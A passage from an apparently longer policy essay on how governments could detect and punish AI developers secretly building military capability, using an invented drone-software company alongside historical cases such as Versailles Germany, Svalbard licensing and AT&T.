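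An AI developer would have few supporters of this kind. Its rivals might welcome limits on it, and foreign governments certainly would, but its own government might want the weapons. Its employees are the closest equivalent to the islanders, as when Google's protested against Project Maven in 2018. But employees can quit or be replaced, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons seven years later.

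### Gaza

Security Council Resolution 2803, adopted in November 2025, endorsed a US plan that would demilitarise Gaza while armed groups there still held weapons. It authorised an international force to help destroy military infrastructure and prevent anyone from rebuilding it. Under the plan, independent monitors are to verify that the groups have put their weapons permanently beyond use. Israeli forces are to withdraw according to standards and deadlines that are linked to demilitarisation and that Israel helps set. Israel therefore has a say in whether the other side has done enough, as the Allies did in Germany.

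An earlier system in Gaza shows how difficult it is to track civilian goods after their sale. After the 2014 war, builders needed cement to repair homes, and Hamas needed it for tunnels. Israel, the Palestinian Authority and the United Nations agreed to track each delivery from the border to an approved buyer, with UN monitors visiting warehouses and building sites. A black market soon appeared. In April 2016 Israel suspended private imports for several weeks, accusing Hamas of taking cement, and families with damaged houses had to wait. Software would be even harder to track than cement because it can be copied without limit.

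### A data centre closed to military work

Suppose Larkfield, the invented drone-software company, opened a data centre and promised to keep military work out of it. A regulator could use much of Norway's system. Larkfield would need a licence for the site and one for each large customer, and would have to report changes in ownership and send its usage records to the regulator every day. If the company lost its licence, officials could disconnect the power and seal the building, as they can at SvalSat.

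Licensing each customer works on Svalbard because satellites are few, expensive and easy to identify. Larkfield might have millions of customers, so the regulator could license only those that used a great deal of computing, and someone could avoid needing a licence by splitting their use across many small accounts. The records would also be harder to check. Nkom can compare an antenna log with the satellite's orbit, which KSAT cannot change. For a data centre, the nearest equivalents are the electricity company's meter and the chip maker's sales records, which would show how much computing Larkfield had done, but not for whom or why.

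The other difficulty is that customers accept Norway's conditions partly because Svalbard is one of the few places on Earth from which they can reach a polar satellite on every orbit. Larkfield's customers, by contrast, could switch to a data centre in another country within hours and would notice little difference.

Even the Svalbard ban applies only to the place, and it doesn't stop KSAT from serving armed forces through its stations elsewhere in the world. An army that Nkom turns away may get its pictures an hour or two later, which is probably one reason NATO governments tolerate the rule. Larkfield could similarly keep one site entirely civilian while training targeting models at another. A closed site would help foreign customers trust what happened there, but a law meant to keep Larkfield from gaining military power would have to cover all its sites, its subsidiaries and any computing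 it rented.

The Svalbard rules restrain the government as well as the company, since Norway has refused its closest ally. But the same government writes the regulation, issues the licences, part-owns KSAT and hears appeals through a ministry. Nkom may also grant exemptions, but only within the limits of international law, set here by Article 9 of the Svalbard Treaty, which Norway cannot change alone. A government that closed a data centre to military work by ordinary domestic law could reopen it to its own army by amending that law.

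## Penalties, and whether anyone imposes them

Inspectors and licensing officials can catch a developer breaking the rules, but the developer also has to expect to lose more than it gained. If a violation is worth G to a company, the chance of detection is p and the penalty is F, the violation pays when:

G > p × F

Many executives would obey the law even when this condition favors cheating, because they agree with the law or fear disgrace, but the condition matters for those who would not.

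*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of complying with Indian data-protection law with the expected cost of breaking it. In its example, a company can spend 100 million rupees a year on complying, or save the money and take a 15% risk of suffering a breach that the regulator detects and punishes. It would then lose 2.5 billion rupees in fines and another billion through damage to its reputation, so the expected cost of cheating is 525 million rupees. Even a 3% risk would make complying worthwhile. The authors conclude that the fine is already big enough and that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more. For AI developers, though, the fines are far too small.

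### What the current fines would cost

Suppose Larkfield, the invented drone-software company, could make $2 billion by secretly developing a targeting model that the law forbids, and that ten random inspections give officials a 24% chance of catching it. No current AI law contains such a ban, so assume officials can impose only the fines those laws set for false or missing reports.

Assume also that Larkfield has Anthropic's revenue, which was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion. If the fourth quarter matches that, the total for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

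California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York originally planned maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois chose the same amounts as New York's final law in July, as National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps EU fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15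 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Maximum fine for Larkfield | Expected fine at 24% detection |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $240,000 |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | $720,000 |
| EU, fine imposed in 2026 | $138 million | $33 million |
| EU, fine imposed in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | About $360 million |

Larkfield would gain by cheating under each of these laws. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.24, or about $8.3 billion, roughly 17% of its 2026 revenue. A court could reach that total by confiscating the $2 billion and adding a fine of $6.3 billion. California's attorney general would have to prove more than 8,000 separate violations to reach it.

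Better detection would reduce the penalty needed. If good tips raised the chance of detection to 75%, a penalty of $2.7 billion would be enough. But none of the fines in the table would deter Larkfield even if inspectors were certain to catch it, because each is smaller than the gain.

The EU bases its maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, which weakens the penalty for fast-growing companies. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, 3% of last year's revenue is about 0.3% of this year's. The same 3% maximum applies when a developer refuses to let officials evaluate its model, so a company hiding something worse might prefer to refuse and pay the fine.

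Larkfield could also lose customers if its cheating were exposed. If it lost $7 billion of business on top of a $1.5 billion fine, cheating would no longer be profitable. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) suggests that public shaming may hurt some companies more than a fine does. Shaming is a less reliable deterrent for weapons work, since news that Larkfield had built an excellent targeting model might bring in new customers.

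Officials also don't always impose the maximum penalty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators find harsh penalties hard to justify for isolated failures, and that a company that followed official guidance often only has to fix the problem. That leniency is reasonable for an accident, but a developer hiding weapons work would try hard to make a violation look accidental.

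Higher fines can also encourage avoidance. The EU AI Act's largest fines, 7% of global revenue or €35 million, apply to a short list of banned practices. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that heavy penalties combined with high compliance costs encourage companies to obey the letter of the Act while working around it. Facing a possible $8.3 billion fine, Larkfield might have a nominally independent company do the work.

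No fine would deter an executive who expects to take over the government, because nobody could collect it afterwards. To stop him, officials need legal remedies that take away his means of breaking the law, and they have to use them before he is ready to act.

### Stronger remedies

US agencies can already debar a company for serious misconduct, which excludes it from federal contracts, usually for up to three years. The supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic is another way to exclude a company. Exclusion doesn't affect most civilian customers, but the state loses a supplier. Jeanne Pascal, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency, considered debarring BP after a string of accidents. She told reporters in 2010 that the Defense Department had said it relied heavily on BP's fuel for its operations in the Middle East. The agency did suspend BP from new contracts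 in 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and lifted the suspension in 2014. Exclusion would also have little effect on a company that never wanted military customers and was building the drones for itself.

Withdrawing a licence can close a business. Germany can withdraw an arms maker's licence, and the US State Department can revoke an export licence. No American law yet requires a licence to run an AI model. New York will come closest in January, when large developers will need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model there, but they get one by filing a form and paying a share of the regulator's costs.

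If Larkfield had one licence for everything, revoking it would hurt its ordinary customers most. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. A regulator would hesitate to cut off that many companies over one secret project, so a separate licence for military work would be easier to withdraw.

In 2002, US prosecutors learned how destructive the loss of a licence can be. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for the energy company Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed. Almost none of its roughly 85,000 employees had anything to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Only four large accounting firms remained, and when one of them, KPMG, admitted that year to selling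 illegal tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of pursuing a conviction.

A court order can be much narrower. US law on chemical weapons lets the government ask a judge to stop someone who is still preparing to do forbidden work. A statute on military AI could let a judge order Larkfield to stop training one model, disconnect it from the drones and preserve the records, without disrupting service to its customers. If the company disobeyed, the judge could fine it daily and jail its executives for contempt. In Europe, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine, again up to 3% of turnover. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not necessarily stop the developer from using it internally.

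Judges rely on the executive branch to enforce their orders if a company resists. In the United States, the marshals who would go to the company's data centre belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

Shareholders pay a company's fines, so a fine may hardly affect the executive who chose to cheat. Personal liability affects that executive directly, without interrupting customers' service. Some American laws punish managers for violations they had the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, although his fine was only $250. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a British model from finance, where senior managers can face penalties for breaking conduct rules and their firms must report the breach. Congress could require a named executive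 at each AI developer to answer for its declarations, with prison for knowingly false ones. A president who wanted the weapons could pardon that executive for federal crimes but not for state ones, so states have a good reason to keep their laws against private armies and update them to cover drones.

Forced separation would make Larkfield sell its drone factories and keep only its AI business. Courts can break up companies under antitrust law, but the government has to prove harm to competition, which is a poor measure of whether a company is dangerous. Congress can also order a separation directly. In 1934 it barred companies with airmail contracts from owning aircraft manufacturers, and the largest aviation group split into Boeing, United Air Lines and the engine maker United Aircraft. Separation would put Larkfield's model and factories under different managers, either of whom could refuse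 to join a plot. Customers might pay more for a delivery drone whose software came from another company, and the army would have to deal with two suppliers.

Seizing a developer's computing capacity is the most drastic remedy. After a conviction under the chemical weapons law, the government can take the property used in the crime, which might include a data centre. Without a statute, the president would have trouble seizing a data centre. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

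Developers also rent much of their computing from other companies. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and some of it with Amazon and Google. Officials could order such suppliers to stop serving a developer, which would be quicker than seizing buildings that other companies also use. But the order would also abruptly cut off the developer's ordinary customers.

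A government that seized the chips and the model would acquire whatever Larkfield had built, including the forbidden part. People who fear the government should want a law that requires officials to destroy the military model under a court's supervision.

### Germany in 1935 and 1936

Germany secretly evaded its military limits for years, then broke them openly in March 1935. Hitler announced that the country had an air force and would bring back conscription to build an army of 36 divisions instead of the permitted ten.

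In April, Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa and agreed to oppose further treaty breaches. The League of Nations condemned Germany but imposed no penalty. Two months later, without consulting France, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, well above the Versailles limits. Britain, one of the governments responsible for the limits, had therefore legalised a violation in return for a promise to limit its size. Hitler cancelled the agreement in 1939.

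On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, the border region where the Versailles and Locarno treaties forbade them. Hitler told the German parliament the same day, so other governments knew of the violation immediately. France and Britain protested, and the Council of the League of Nations found that Germany had broken its obligations, but nobody sent troops or imposed economic sanctions.

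France had punished a smaller violation of the same rule in 1920. When Germany sent extra soldiers into the demilitarised Ruhr to put down an uprising, French troops occupied Frankfurt within days and stayed for about six weeks. Germany was too weak to resist then, but by 1936 it was rearming quickly, and punishing it looked far more dangerous.

France had a caretaker government, and an election was weeks away. Its generals had prepared to defend the border and had no small force ready to march into Germany. They overestimated German troop numbers because they counted police and party militias. The war minister, General Louis Maurin, advised ministers to order general mobilisation or do nothing. Ministers did not want to mobilise just before an election and while the franc was weak, and they were even less willing to do so without Britain.

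Neither British ministers nor most of the public wanted to fight over Germany's right to put soldiers on its own territory. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that ministers understood the Nazi threat and expected a war eventually. They believed the military balance had already shifted towards Germany and that British rearmament could restore it by the end of the decade, so delay seemed to favour Britain. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose book is discussed in *The American Conservative*, adds that the British government feared a quick victory would only increase the German desire for revenge.

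Winston Churchill later wrote that no war had ever been easier to stop, and New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) describes how widely people came to share his view of 1936 as a lost chance. Historians today are more sympathetic to the British and French governments, since neither had an army ready to march or a public that wanted it to. The governments may have been right that acting in 1936 would be hard, and still have let Hitler become harder to stop. Penalties would have been easier to impose in the 1920s, when the violations were small.

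The deterrence condition needs another term to cover this. If q is the chance that a government punishes a violation it has detected, the violation pays when:

G > p × q × F

In the Rhineland, the chance of detection (p) was 1 and the chance of punishment once detected (q) was close to 0, so the size of the penalty in the treaties hardly mattered. If Larkfield thinks there is an even chance that the government won't impose the penalty, the amount needed to deter it doubles from $8.3 billion to $16.7 billion.

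### Rearming West Germany

The Allies enforced German disarmament after the Second World War until they wanted German soldiers. In September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told Britain and France that Western Europe's defence needed German divisions.

France, which had been under German occupation only six years earlier, proposed putting small German units into a European army, so that West Germany would have soldiers but no army of its own. In 1952, West Germany and five other countries signed a treaty to create this force, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954. The governments then agreed to let West Germany into NATO and planned a West German army of 12 divisions. The country's armed forces were to number about 500,000, five times what Versailles had allowed Germany's army. Meanwhile, the Soviet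 Union had been building up military units in East Germany, at first calling them police.

Some limits on West Germany's warships and other conventional weapons remained. Its allies relaxed them over the following decades and lifted the last in the mid-1980s.

This decision was defensible because West Germany was a democracy by then, its divisions served under NATO command, and the Soviet threat was real. Nor had a violator forced the Allies to give up the limits, as Hitler had. But the limits had looked permanent in 1945, and five years later the strongest government enforcing them had changed its mind.

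### When the government needs the developer

A government that relies on an AI developer for defence would face some of the same calculations as Paris and London. Suppose Larkfield runs the software for the army's drones, and inspectors find it has also been building armed drones for itself. If the Pentagon cuts Larkfield off, the army loses its drone software for months. During a war, the Pentagon would probably ask prosecutors to wait.

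The US military has made this kind of request before. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the telephone company AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which also worked on missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the Justice Department, urging it to drop its demand for a separation in order to protect national defence. A congressional inquiry later found that AT&T had helped write the letter. The case ended in 1956 with AT&T still owning Western Electric.

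The Pentagon objected again in 1981, when the Justice Department was pursuing another case to break up AT&T. This time the Justice Department went ahead, and the breakup took effect in 1984. A government that depends on a company is more reluctant to punish it, but determined officials can still do so.

A government might also want the forbidden capability for itself. Suppose Larkfield had secretly built the world's best drone swarm while a rival state was working on its own. The president could prosecute the company or give it a contract, and a contract would get the government a swarm much sooner than starting its own programme. But if the president chose the contract, other developers would learn that breaking the ban can win them one too, and the private army that the ban was meant to prevent would still exist, with official protection.

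California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The federal government could therefore exempt a developer from part of the law by writing conflicting terms into a contract.

The Pentagon has punished a leading AI developer for refusing some military uses, but no government has yet punished a developer for having too much military capability. An executive could reasonably conclude that building weapons for the government is safer than refusing to.

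### Making penalties harder to avoid

One response is to give several bodies the power to punish. The US Justice Department may want to protect an army supplier, but a state attorney general answers to different voters and doesn't need the president's permission to prosecute. The European Commission has little reason to care about the Pentagon's software.

A violation is more likely to be punished if each authority can act alone. If three authorities each have an independent 50% chance of acting against a violation, the chance that at least one will is 87.5%. If all three must agree, it falls to 12.5%. The powers that could have punished Germany in 1936 were closer to the second case, because France would not act without Britain.

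Private lawsuits could add enforcers, but New York's law does not create a right to bring them, and only the attorney general can sue under California's. More enforcers would mean more officials who could harass an innocent company. It would be safer to let any of them bring a case but have a judge decide on heavy penalties.

Another reply is to make penalties automatic, so that a government has to take a public step to spare the violator. The United States tried this from 1985, when a law cut off most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush signed the certificate every year through 1989, while Pakistan was helping to arm the rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. In 1990, after those troops had left, Bush stopped signing and the aid ended.

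A stricter law, passed in 1994, required sanctions on countries that tested nuclear weapons. President Clinton imposed them within weeks of India's and Pakistan's tests in May 1998. By July Congress had made an exception for food exports, which helped American wheat farmers, and it later let the president waive most of the other sanctions. President George W. Bush removed the remaining test-related sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help again.

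Automatic penalties work better when someone other than the official who needs the violator decides whether a violation occurred. An AI law could give that decision to an inspectorate or a court. It could also make a military licence expire every six months unless inspectors certify the developer, or require developers to deposit money that they lose after a proven violation. Congress could still repeal any of these rules, but it would have to vote in public.

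The government can also avoid depending on one company. In 2003 the US Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of documents from its rival Lockheed Martin while the two were competing for rocket launches. It took about $1 billion of launches away from Boeing, gave most of them to Lockheed and suspended three Boeing units from new contracts for 20 months. It could do this because Lockheed also had a suitable rocket, though it still made exceptions for some Boeing launches. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses with the government's approval, and for years afterwards the Air Force had no comparable American alternative.

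Switching AI suppliers should be easier than switching rockets, since several developers sell similar general-purpose models. The army would have to prepare by keeping its own data, testing a second model and avoiding software that works with only one supplier. But each additional supplier would be another company with military capabilities for inspectors to watch.
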